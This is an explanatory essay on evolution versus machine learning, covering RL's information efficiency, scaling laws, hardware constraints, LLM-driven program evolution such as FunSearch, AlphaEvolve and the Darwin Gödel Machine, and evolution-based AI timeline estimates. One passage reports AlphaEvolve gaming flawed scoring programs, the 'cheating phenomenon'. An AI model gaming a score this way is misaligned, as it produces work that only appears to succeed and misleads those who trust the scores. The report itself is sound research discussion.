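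The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information language models get from two kinds of training. These models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage, a model predicts the next token of existing text and then receives the right answer. With about 100,000 possible tokens, each answer can carry at most 16 bits, and Ord estimates that it carries about 3 bits once the model has learned what is predictable. In reinforcement learning, a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens and then passes or fails gets at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that an attempt at the longest tasks models could manage in 2025 takes about a million tokens, in which case pre-training supplies around three million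 times as much information per token.

Learning whether an attempt succeeded provides at most one bit of information, and a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average attempt yields 0.08 bits. Developers can therefore get more information from each attempt by choosing tasks of the right difficulty, which natural selection cannot do.

Even so, the waste is much smaller than evolution's. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for every token, with two operations per parameter, writing a million tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Learning from them takes about three times as much, so gaining one bit from them takes a little under 10¹⁸ FLOP in total. In Hledík and colleagues' example of organisms with human brains, the most efficient selection their limit allows would need over 10²⁵ FLOP per bit. The two kinds of bit measure somewhat different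 things, but a factor of ten million is large enough to allow for that.

### Why so few bits go so far

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, it is odd that it has improved language models so much. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose author had at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, describes finding this mysterious. Ord warned that his figures are only upper limits, and that some information is more valuable than other information. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, but not to know the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

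The number of bits in a signal limits how many options it can distinguish, but not how much better the chosen option is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that picking one of eight finished training runs conveys at most log₂ 8, or 3, bits. Yet one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. Suppose a pretrained model already uses a good method of proof in one attempt out of a thousand. Singling out that method takes about 10 bits. Learning mathematics from nothing would take far more, but pre-training has already supplied that information. Similarly, a population that already carries useful variation has an advantage over one that must wait for new mutations.

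On this explanation, reinforcement learning should work best where pre-training has already put the right behaviour within reach. Ord suspected a related effect, that the training makes models very good at the tasks they practise but adds less ability elsewhere, though he did not measure this.

A separate dispute concerns how fast the returns diminish. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated that matching the gain from letting a model reason 100 times longer takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He compared two curves that OpenAI had published for its o1 model on a mathematics contest. Letting the model reason 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal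 axes, and that a few points on a chart are weak evidence. It also cited a much smaller-scale comparison in which a better algorithm gave a curve more than twice as steep as the standard one's.

The shortage of bits alone could not explain a shallow slope either. If every gain took 10,000 times as much computation from the start, the curve would shift sideways but keep the same slope.

### Getting more out of each attempt

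In long tasks, it is also hard to work out which of many actions caused the result, a problem called credit assignment. According to *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026), training that applies the final reward to every step strengthens useless actions that happened to occur in successful attempts and weakens useful ones that occurred in failures. Similarly, a gene can spread in evolution without being useful, because it sits near one that selection favours. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such systems, calls credit assignment and feedback on individual steps the field's central technical problem, because a reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

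*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that uses the error messages earlier methods threw away. After a model fails, for example by writing a program that crashes because line 73 divides by zero, the method shows it the question again with the error message. It then calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token of its original answer. Training weakens the tokens that have become less likely, where the model has in effect found its mistake, and strengthens those that have become more likely. This adds little computation because the model doesn't have to write a new answer.

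On a set of programming problems, the method reached 48.8% accuracy, against 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final level with a quarter as many attempts. GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same question, so it learns nothing when they all fail, but the method can still learn from their different error messages. On biology questions, however, GRPO was ahead by about three percentage points after five hours of training, for both models that Hübotter and colleagues tested. The method also depends on an environment that explains failures and a model good enough to understand the explanations, and they found that larger models gained more from it.

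Other researchers try to reward the right steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives more credit to actions that look more likely once the attempt is known to have succeeded than they did beforehand. *Self-Credit* (2026) notes that such methods usually need additional attempts, or knowledge that isn't available midway through a task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) notes that a score can count any sub-tasks finished in a failed attempt. It also cites work in which predicting the reward early improved training on programming tasks and reduced the compute that attempts needed.

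However, somebody has to choose each reward for an intermediate step, and the maze shows how that choice can go wrong. A model that is rewarded for each sub-task may learn to complete sub-tasks that don't help it finish the whole task. A pass-or-fail reward at the end is unlikely to go wrong in this way if the test is sound, which is the main reason to use it even though it gives little information.

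### Training runs as generations

A full-scale training run of a large language model takes weeks or months. The run changes the model's parameters a very large number of times, but it tests only once each choice that developers fix beforehand, such as the network's structure and most of the mix of data. For these choices, a run is like a generation in evolution. If a run takes three months, a developer can fit in four a year, one after another, which is about as fast as mice breed and 100 times faster than people do.

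An expensive training run can produce a disappointing model. According to Ord, OpenAI used about ten times as much pre-training for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, and then quietly retired the model. Natural selection also discards most variants, but it tests millions at once, whereas only a handful of companies can afford a training run as large as GPT-4.5's.

Developers therefore test most ideas on small models and use scaling laws to predict the results at full size. Scaling laws relate a model's error to the computation, data or parameters that went into it. Over a wide range, the part of the error that training can still remove falls by roughly the same percentage each time the computation doubles, so a developer can train small models of several sizes and extend the trend to full size. Ten tests that each use a thousandth of the full run's computation take 1% as much computation as the full run.

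The best design at small scale may not be the best at large scale. Suppose design A's removable error is C^(−0.10), where C is the amount of computation, and design B's is 1.3 × C^(−0.14).

| Computation (C) | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Design B loses every comparison below about 700 units of computation, so a developer who keeps only the winners of small tests will never build it. A developer who looks at the trend will notice that B improves faster, but the forecast is still sensitive to small errors. If the estimate of B's exponent is wrong by 0.01, the prediction for 1,000 units is off by 7%, while the designs actually differ there by only 1.4%.

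Scaling laws also predict a model's error, not the abilities people ultimately want from it. Ord recalls that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had many abilities that their developers did not know about until the public tried them. Epoch AI's criticism of the o1 chart suggests that the trends are less reliable for reinforcement learning. Some problems appear only in long training runs. A developer who stopped training the simulated ant after 2 million steps would have seen steady progress and no sign of the collapse that followed.

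### Chips that need customers

Engineers can spend years on a design that doesn't work yet, as long as somebody pays for it. Money tends to go to things that already work, so engineers face a mild form of evolution's need for viable intermediates.

Neural networks are the best-known case of a method that had to wait for suitable hardware. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Most of the algorithms for deep neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but by Hooker's count they took about three more decades to be widely accepted. She attributes much of the delay to the processors of the time, which executed instructions one after another and lost time moving every intermediate result to and from memory. Training a deep network consists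 mostly of simple multiplications that could be done in parallel.

Some engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but there were too few buyers to pay for improved versions. The chip that eventually succeeded, the graphics processing unit (GPU), was developed for video games. Researchers began to train networks on GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

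Algorithms and chips depend on each other, like the beetle's jaw and muscle. A new kind of algorithm runs badly on the old chips, and a new kind of chip has no customers without the algorithm. GPUs avoided this problem because gamers bought every generation for reasons unrelated to neural networks. Similarly, the lung in Jacob's example began as part of a fish's gullet.

When Hooker wrote, designing a new chip typically took two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million, and the chip paid off only if it stayed in use for more than three years. Chip makers therefore support methods that already have customers. The specialized chips of the late 2010s, such as Google's TPU, speed up the matrix multiplications that standard networks need, so unusual network designs fall further behind. One such design, the capsule network, was meant to handle rotated objects and the way parts make up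 a whole better than standard image networks do. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs.

Hooker accepts that nobody can rerun history with different chips, so it is hard to know what an idea would have achieved on hardware that suited it. Capsule networks, for example, may not have been better. Neural networks are stronger evidence, because we know that they worked once the hardware arrived. But unsuitable hardware only delayed them, because researchers preserved the idea in their papers while other methods did better, whereas a lineage of beetles with a promising jaw that did not yet help it would have died out.

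Compatibility with older products constrains designs in a similar way. In 2001 Intel began selling Itanium, a processor with an entirely new instruction set, which ran existing PC programs slowly. Buyers and software firms each had little reason to switch before the other did. In 2003 its rival AMD extended the old instruction set instead, so old programs ran at full speed and new ones could use the additions. Intel adopted the extension a year later.

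A company can still cross such a valley if it controls both of the parts that have to change. Apple has moved its Mac computers to an incompatible family of processors three times, each time supplying software that let old programs run on the new machines. It could plan the chip and the translator together and absorb the cost of the change, which a population can't do. Most firms have less freedom to do this. They can raise money for a product that doesn't exist yet, but their investors usually want a working prototype and some paying customers before funding the next stage.

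## What changes when a language model proposes the mutations?

Natural mutations are blind, but a language model that has learned from a lot of code can suggest changes that are much more likely to help. In the last few years, researchers have built searches in which such a model writes the new variants and the rest works like evolution. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the approach to Evolution through Large Models, a method that Joel Lehman, one of the inventors of novelty search, developed with colleagues. Researchers can measure how much the model helps by replacing its mutations with blind ones and comparing the results.

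### Two programs and an empty heading

Google DeepMind's FunSearch is the simplest well-known example. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the cap set problem. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, in a grid where each coordinate has three possible values and lines wrap around at the edges. The problem is to find how large a cap set can be. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, so the number of possible sets of points has almost 2,000 digits.

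FunSearch searches for a short Python function that gives every point a priority, rather than searching through the sets themselves. A fixed program then goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one to the set unless it would complete a line. The first version of the function gives every point a priority of zero.

In each round, FunSearch picks two functions from its store, favouring short ones with high scores. It puts them in a prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the worse one first, and adds only the heading of a version 2. The language model writes the rest of version 2, which can carry on whatever made version 1 better than version 0. A scoring program runs the new function and counts the points in the resulting set. FunSearch discards functions that crash, take too long or produce an invalid set, and stores the others with their scores.

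The store consists of separate islands that evolve independently, like the groups in Wright's divided species. Periodically, FunSearch deletes the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of one of the best functions from the surviving islands. A good function therefore spreads to other islands without having to outcompete the functions there.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. If each run made about a million proposals, each success took about 35 million proposals on average.

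### Swapping the model for chance

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced the language model with a program that inserted, deleted or altered arithmetic operations at random. The test problem was related to cap sets, and a perfect score was 3,003. Two of five runs with the language model reached that score, which took about two million programs. With random mutation, every run stalled at least 240 short, even after more than 50 million programs.

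The researchers had tried to tune the random mutations so that they could reproduce FunSearch's best functions, which favors random mutation in the comparison. Random mutation still reached about 92% of a perfect score, better than the researchers expected, and they attributed this to the fixed program and the evolutionary loop. But it never reached a perfect score, so the language model did more than speed up the same search. Evolution was also necessary, because no run reached a perfect score when the model kept writing functions from the original prompt without seeing its earlier successes.

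Blind mutation can beat a language model on some measures. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compares the two on designing codes that protect quantum computers from errors. A genetic algorithm that mutated formulas of the same form as the language model's scored 47% higher, using 14,000 tests to the model's 213,000. But the score measured how much information the codes could store, and the model's best codes withstood errors better. The genetic algorithm received no feedback on how well its codes withstood errors, so the comparison doesn't show which method designs better codes.

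### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, in May 2025. It can rewrite whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). It uses a fast model for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas, and its prompts can include research papers and the results of earlier tests. AlphaEvolve runs new programs on easy tests first and moves only those that do well on to harder ones, much as in successive halving.

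AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals where FunSearch needed millions, so it can use around 100 hours of computing to test each one, or about 100,000 hours for a thousand tests.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, the tables of numbers that neural networks multiply all the time. The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. It also improved on the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes.

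AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method indirectly, by improving a standard program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. Over 15 mutations it added, among other things, random noise to the search and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole or half values. The language model proposed changes to the program, which still used derivatives to search for the method.

AlphaEvolve also improved the formula that decides which machine in Google's data centres gets each new job. A bad choice can leave a machine with spare memory but no spare processor time. AlphaEvolve started from the formula in use, tested candidates on a simulator of past workloads, and found a better formula only a few lines long. After Google introduced it everywhere, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This is Google's own figure, but the company had a reason to measure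 it carefully because it was about to rely on the formula.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis was less impressed by the mathematics. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he points out that when the new method is used repeatedly on large matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n^2.79, where n is the number of rows, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method. Theorists already know methods that achieve n^2.37, though these are completely impractical. Davis also complains that DeepMind published only the problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, and did not say how many attempts or how much human work they took.

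### Sixty-seven problems

Much of the missing information came in November 2025, when Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner published *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Wagner had also helped write the original AlphaEvolve paper. They applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and reported the failures too. The system matched the best known solution in most cases and beat it in several.

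A call to a language model is slow, while a computer can test a simple candidate almost instantly. So when Georgiev and colleagues only wanted a good solution, they had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for solutions, instead of the solutions themselves. Each program had a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve the best solution so far, and could try millions of candidates. Programs that explored widely tended to win early in a run, and programs that made fine adjustments tended to win later. Unlike a species, the search always kept its best solution while it tried new ways to improve it.

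The searches needed human help. One problem was to find the smallest Nikodym set in a grid of q × q points, which is a set where every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only some multiple of q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, but not how. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually found sets that left out the full number. For q = 10,201, that is about a million points instead of something on the order of 100,000. Once it had the number, the model may have recalled a published method, or spent less effort refining a poor one.

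Experts always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did, because they gave it better advice. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve also exploited mistakes in the scoring programs. Suppose a solution must be a function that is never negative, but the scoring program checks only a thousand points. A function that dips below zero between those points can then get a high score. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". Bun's test suite had the same weakness, but here thousands of competing proposals could exploit it.

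AlphaEvolve did best when the score changed smoothly. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, which gives no credit for near misses. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding solutions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had time to look for, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

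### Keeping the weaker ancestors

A coding agent is a language model together with a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) presents a search in which coding agents improve that program while the language model stays the same. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for an AI that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

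In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent reads the records of its own test results, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent takes a coding test. It joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This loosens the rule that every intermediate must survive. The system picks high scorers more often and agents with many offspring less often, but every agent has some chance of being picked.

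The first agent solved 20% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 problems used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole set. The best of many agents on a small test usually owes part of its score to luck. The improvement was still real, because it carried over to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of SWE-bench problems with the first agent's code and 59.5% with the best agent's.

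The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, in rounds 4 and 56. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both. But if an agent solves 40% of 60 problems, the standard error of its score is about six percentage points, so one or both may not really have been worse.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search without an archive, always changing the newest agent that could still edit code. This version did worse on both benchmarks, because a bad change made later improvements harder. The result is good evidence that being able to return to earlier agents helps, but weaker evidence that keeping inferior ancestors helps, because the search without an archive couldn't return even to its best agent.

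*ShinkaEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, includes a more informative comparison for judging the role of weak ancestors. A search that always changed its best program so far worked well at first but soon stopped improving, while one that favoured good programs but sometimes changed weaker ones kept improving.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform as a group. Natural selection has no such measure. Another group of systems, Hyperagents, can also change how they modify themselves. In the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

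### Asking the model many times

All these systems add many components to a language model, and a simpler method might do as well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One method generated many programs independently with the model and kept the best. The other also showed the model a random selection of its earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

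Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method that showed earlier programs did so on six. The latter also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with a smaller budget. It fell far short on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve had found 593, while neither simple method got beyond 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached only 402. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the scores for single problems are uncertain.

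Gideoni and colleagues found that how people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality, a problem from Fourier analysis where lower is better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions, all three methods that they ran reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large. Similarly, ShinkaEvolve matched its published result on a circle-packing problem in three of three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three without the hints.

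Noise in the tests can also cancel the benefit of selection. Gideoni and colleagues had several methods design programs that answer competition mathematics questions. The winning programs had often scored well by luck, and on new questions all of them did worse than a simple program that asks the model several times and takes a majority vote.

Other comparisons favour evolution. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did significantly worse when they showed the model only the starting program each time. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gives each method 64 proposals on a task in managing mobile networks, with ten runs of each. Evolution kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first proposals. These results are compatible with those of Gideoni and colleagues if most of the benefit comes from letting the model see its earlier work rather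 than from elaborate rules for choosing which programs to show.

Rankings of search strategies also depend on the computing budget. *Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three strategies on five tasks, varying the number and length of runs. On one task, the strategy that ranked worst with one run ranked best with 40. On another, runs of the usual length were far too long, and more restarts would have used the computation better. Most papers in the field report only one number of runs and one run length, so their rankings are weak evidence of which strategy is better.

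### How many tests does an improvement take?

| Search | Programs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch's loop with random mutation | more than 50 million | about 92% of a perfect score |
| FunSearch on the same problem | about 2 million | a perfect score in 2 of 5 runs |
| AlphaEvolve | thousands | records on about 20% of more than 50 problems |
| ShinkaEvolve with $20 per problem | 500 to 800 | matched or beat AlphaEvolve on 3 of 9 problems |
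| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench |

The numbers in the table fall steeply, but the tests also became larger. A program that AlphaEvolve evolves may itself test millions of candidates, and an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine may have to attempt 200 programming problems. The language models improved too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one system's design.

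Better feedback also reduces the number of tests needed. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) describes a search that tells the model which changed component affected which measurement. Backpropagation has a similar advantage over natural selection. On ten of twelve datasets, the search reached a rival system's final score after a median of 31 of 100 rounds.

None of these counts includes the work that made the proposals good. The FunSearch team estimated that one run of two million programs uses 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours, about 0.5% of the energy used to train StarCoder, one of the models they tested. That training relied on code and text that people had written. On one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, AlphaEvolve produced a construction nearly identical to a published one, though nobody had shown it the paper. It may have found the construction independently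 or absorbed it in training.

Relying on human knowledge can also narrow a search. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the concern that language models pull programs towards the standard forms in their training data, and so explore less than they seem to. Some results from other systems fit this. *ShinkaEvolve* did much better when it rejected proposals that nearly repeated earlier ones. Georgiev and colleagues found that a search using only the strongest models sometimes did worse than one that occasionally used cheaper models, perhaps because the cheaper models added variety.

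These searches need an automatic score, so they can't design a drug that somebody has to test on patients. Programs that crash or give invalid answers still leave no descendants. But the model can change many parts of a program at once, as a designer could change the beetle's jaw and muscle together, so a search can often reach a better program even when the intermediate versions would not run.

Some of the foresight is also moving from the evolutionary loop into the model that proposes the mutations. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), each island belongs to one persistent agent that can run its own experiments, such as fitting a parameter or measuring how a program behaves, before it submits a candidate for formal scoring. People have also made discoveries with language models without using an evolutionary system. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*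 (2026) cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who used Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a long-standing problem about paths through a network. Outsiders can't easily test whether a single agent that revises its own work would match AlphaEvolve at equal cost, because no public version of AlphaEvolve allows the comparison, as *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes.

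## Do the handicaps make evolution's computation an upper limit for building intelligence?

Cotra estimates that natural selection used about 10⁴¹ FLOP of computation to produce human intelligence. Engineers may well be able to build something as intelligent as a person with no more than that, since they can largely escape the handicaps evolution worked under. The handicaps alone don't prove this, however, because evolution also had some advantages that engineers lack, and it may have been lucky.

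Karnofsky makes the most careful use of the limit in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He admits that Cotra's method treats computing power as the only real obstacle, and he doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by the brute trial and error the method assumes. But on Cotra's projections, by 2100 somebody could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed, and researchers would have had 80 years to solve the other problems. He therefore puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at two in three, and finds it hard to see why anyone would go below one in three. In this argument the evolution anchor is a fallback, because engineers can repeat what evolution did if nobody finds a better method.

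### A billion years in one

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments based on evolution. The first is that evolution produced intelligence, so the problem is not extremely hard and engineers will probably solve it by some method. This argument requires a separate reason to be optimistic about engineers, and someone who is optimistic enough doesn't need evolution as evidence. The second is that engineers could run a genetic algorithm on fast computers until it had repeated evolution's work. Only the second argument implies a definite amount of computation, so the upper limit depends on it.

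To estimate that amount, Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁹ living insects with 100,000 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has. They multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a neuron takes about 1 FLOP per second in models that lump many neurons together, and about 10¹⁰ in models that follow the electrical activity of each part of the cell. Replaying a billion years in one year means running the simulation a billion times faster than real time.

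They put the result at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one should be about 10³⁴, because 10²⁵ neurons at 1 FLOP per second, sped up a billion times, need 10³⁴ FLOP per second. Over a year, which has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, that adds up to 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, only three times Cotra's figure. The upper end adds up to 3 × 10⁵¹. Whether 10⁴¹ FLOP is more than enough or far too little therefore depends partly on how much of a neuron's activity matters for intelligence.

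When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer performed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, the fastest supercomputer would have reached only 10³¹ FLOP per second after a century.

But they thought that an engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, and often selected against it, because large brains use a lot of energy and slow an animal's growth. In very dangerous places, animals die before they can benefit from learning. Much selection went into unrelated contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it doesn't use the effect of one mutation to predict the effects of similar ones. An engineer could also set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests, which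 would help a population escape local optima.

Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate the total saving, but wrote that it might be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). A saving of 25 orders would reduce even 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to 10¹⁹, a thousand times the speed of the fastest computer of the time. A saving of 5 orders would leave the whole range far beyond the computers of the time. They doubted that the savings would be large enough to make rerunning evolution practical. Cotra likewise treated a simulation of natural selection as a baseline that engineers could improve on.

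### Savings that count only once

Multiplying the estimated savings for each handicap can overstate the total, because different tools often remove the same waste. In the earlier example of a population of a million, a valley 5% deep made an improvement take 5 million times as long as a direct step. An engineer can save nearly all of that time either by protecting the unfit intermediates from selection or by making both changes at once. Using both methods still saves a factor of about 5 million, not the 25 trillion that multiplying would give.

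The items on Shulman and Bostrom's list overlap too. A species stuck on a local optimum keeps producing lethal mutations and fighting parasites. Moving it off the optimum sooner removes some of that waste, so we can't count all of it again as a separate saving. Savings multiply only when they reduce different quantities, such as the number of tests and the computation per test.

Running a replay of evolution faster would not reduce the total computation it takes. But Shulman and Bostrom thought that a good test could use far fewer operations than an animal's brain performs in a lifetime. That would reduce the total, though someone would first have to design such a test.

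### What evolution got free

Cotra's figure covers only the computation inside nervous systems. The animals also needed soil, weather, predators and prey, which the real world supplied. An engineer who reruns evolution on a computer has to simulate some kind of environment, which takes additional computation.

Suppose we give the surroundings as much computation as the brains, 10²⁵ FLOP per second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so a patch ten metres square gets 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second, which a good graphics card can supply and which is enough for a detailed video game. But divided among Cotra's 10²¹ worms, the total gives each only 10,000 FLOP per second, far too little to simulate the ground a worm crawls through. If every worm needed surroundings as detailed as a fairly simple video game, at about 10¹¹ FLOP per second, the total would be 10⁴⁸ FLOP, ten million times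 the anchor.

Shulman and Bostrom thought it unlikely that the best place to evolve intelligence is a close copy of nature. Programs can learn in abstract worlds that take little computation to run, such as games and mathematics, and an engineer could design a world that rewards reasoning instead of fast reflexes. Cotra noted that running a video game takes roughly as much computation as running the program that learns to play it, and that supplying text takes almost none. These points make it plausible that the environment would need little computation, but they also weaken the argument that evolution's computation is an upper limit, because we know only that intelligence can evolve on Earth, and it might not evolve in a simpler world of our own design.

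Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the environment but found it hard to make progress. They turned instead to a limit based on energy, which starts from the sunlight that reaches the Earth and estimates how much computation it could power. Their draft gives 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP if life turned energy into computation as efficiently as the human body does, and 6 × 10⁴⁰ if it matched the human brain. Both are below Cotra's figure. But all the sunlight that has reached the Earth since neurons appeared would allow roughly 10⁴⁷ FLOP at the brain's efficiency. Their figures must therefore be based on a tiny part of that sunlight, and they are only as reliable as the choice of that part.

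Evolution also searched a space that contained human-level intelligence. Some sequence of DNA builds a human brain, and a small change to an animal's DNA usually leaves a working animal. An engineer has to choose which programs to search, and nobody knows how to define a set that is practical to search and certain to contain human-level intelligence. A set of neural networks of one type might not contain it, and then 10⁴¹ FLOP would only find the best network of that type. The set of all programs is broad enough, but a random change to a program usually breaks it, so selection would have few working variants to choose from.

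Yudkowsky raised this objection to Cotra's forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He suspected that a network built like GPT-3 and enlarged to the size of a brain would level off not far above GPT-3's abilities. Five years later, Astral Codex Ten judged that the scaling laws had mostly held. That is evidence against his suspicion, though nobody has trained a network with close to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

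An engineer could also search the space that evolution searched, which we know contains intelligent designs, by simulating genes that grow nerve cells. But the simulation might need to be detailed, which would push the estimate towards the upper end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. They also cite Eric Baum's argument that the organisation of the genome itself helps an evolutionary search. That organisation evolved before the first neurons, so Cotra's total leaves out the computation that produced it.

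### Engineers who skip the search

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* rejects the comparison that the anchor rests on. It instead compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to the training of a model, and an adult to the trained model. In this comparison, engineers take the place of evolution.

Programmers can also give a learning system a whole culture's ideas from the start. Early humans lacked this advantage, and according to the essay, they had no reason to share ideas if nobody was listening and no reason to listen if nobody was sharing.

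This is a good reason not to expect anyone to spend 10⁴¹ FLOP on evolving a brain. The limit could still hold, since a fallback can be real even if nobody uses it. If anything, this suggests that the true requirement is far lower. If 10,000 researchers thought about learning algorithms for 30 years, their brains would perform about 10²⁸ FLOP, a tiny fraction of evolution's total. But nobody can say in advance how many researchers or years a discovery will take, whereas the evolution anchor was attractive because it seemed to require only more computers.

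### How lucky was the Earth?

Evolution's computation on Earth led to one success, and we don't know how many other planets failed. Suppose that intelligence evolves on a fraction p of planets like ours. An engineer who replays evolution will then have to do it 1/p times on average, so the expected computation is

C / p

where C is the amount used on Earth. If one planet in a thousand succeeds, 10⁴¹ FLOP becomes 10⁴⁴.

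Shulman and Bostrom consider a case where p is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even then, every civilisation that evolved would find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet. So our existence does not directly show that p is large.

What our existence does show depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails.

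Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for worlds with more people in them. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at your room number, so afterwards the two are equally likely.

Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would be far more observers like us if it did. Shulman and Bostrom note that this evidence could outweigh even very strong biological evidence to the contrary, an implication some people may find objectionable. People who rely only on the self-sampling assumption have to look for facts that our existence did not guarantee.

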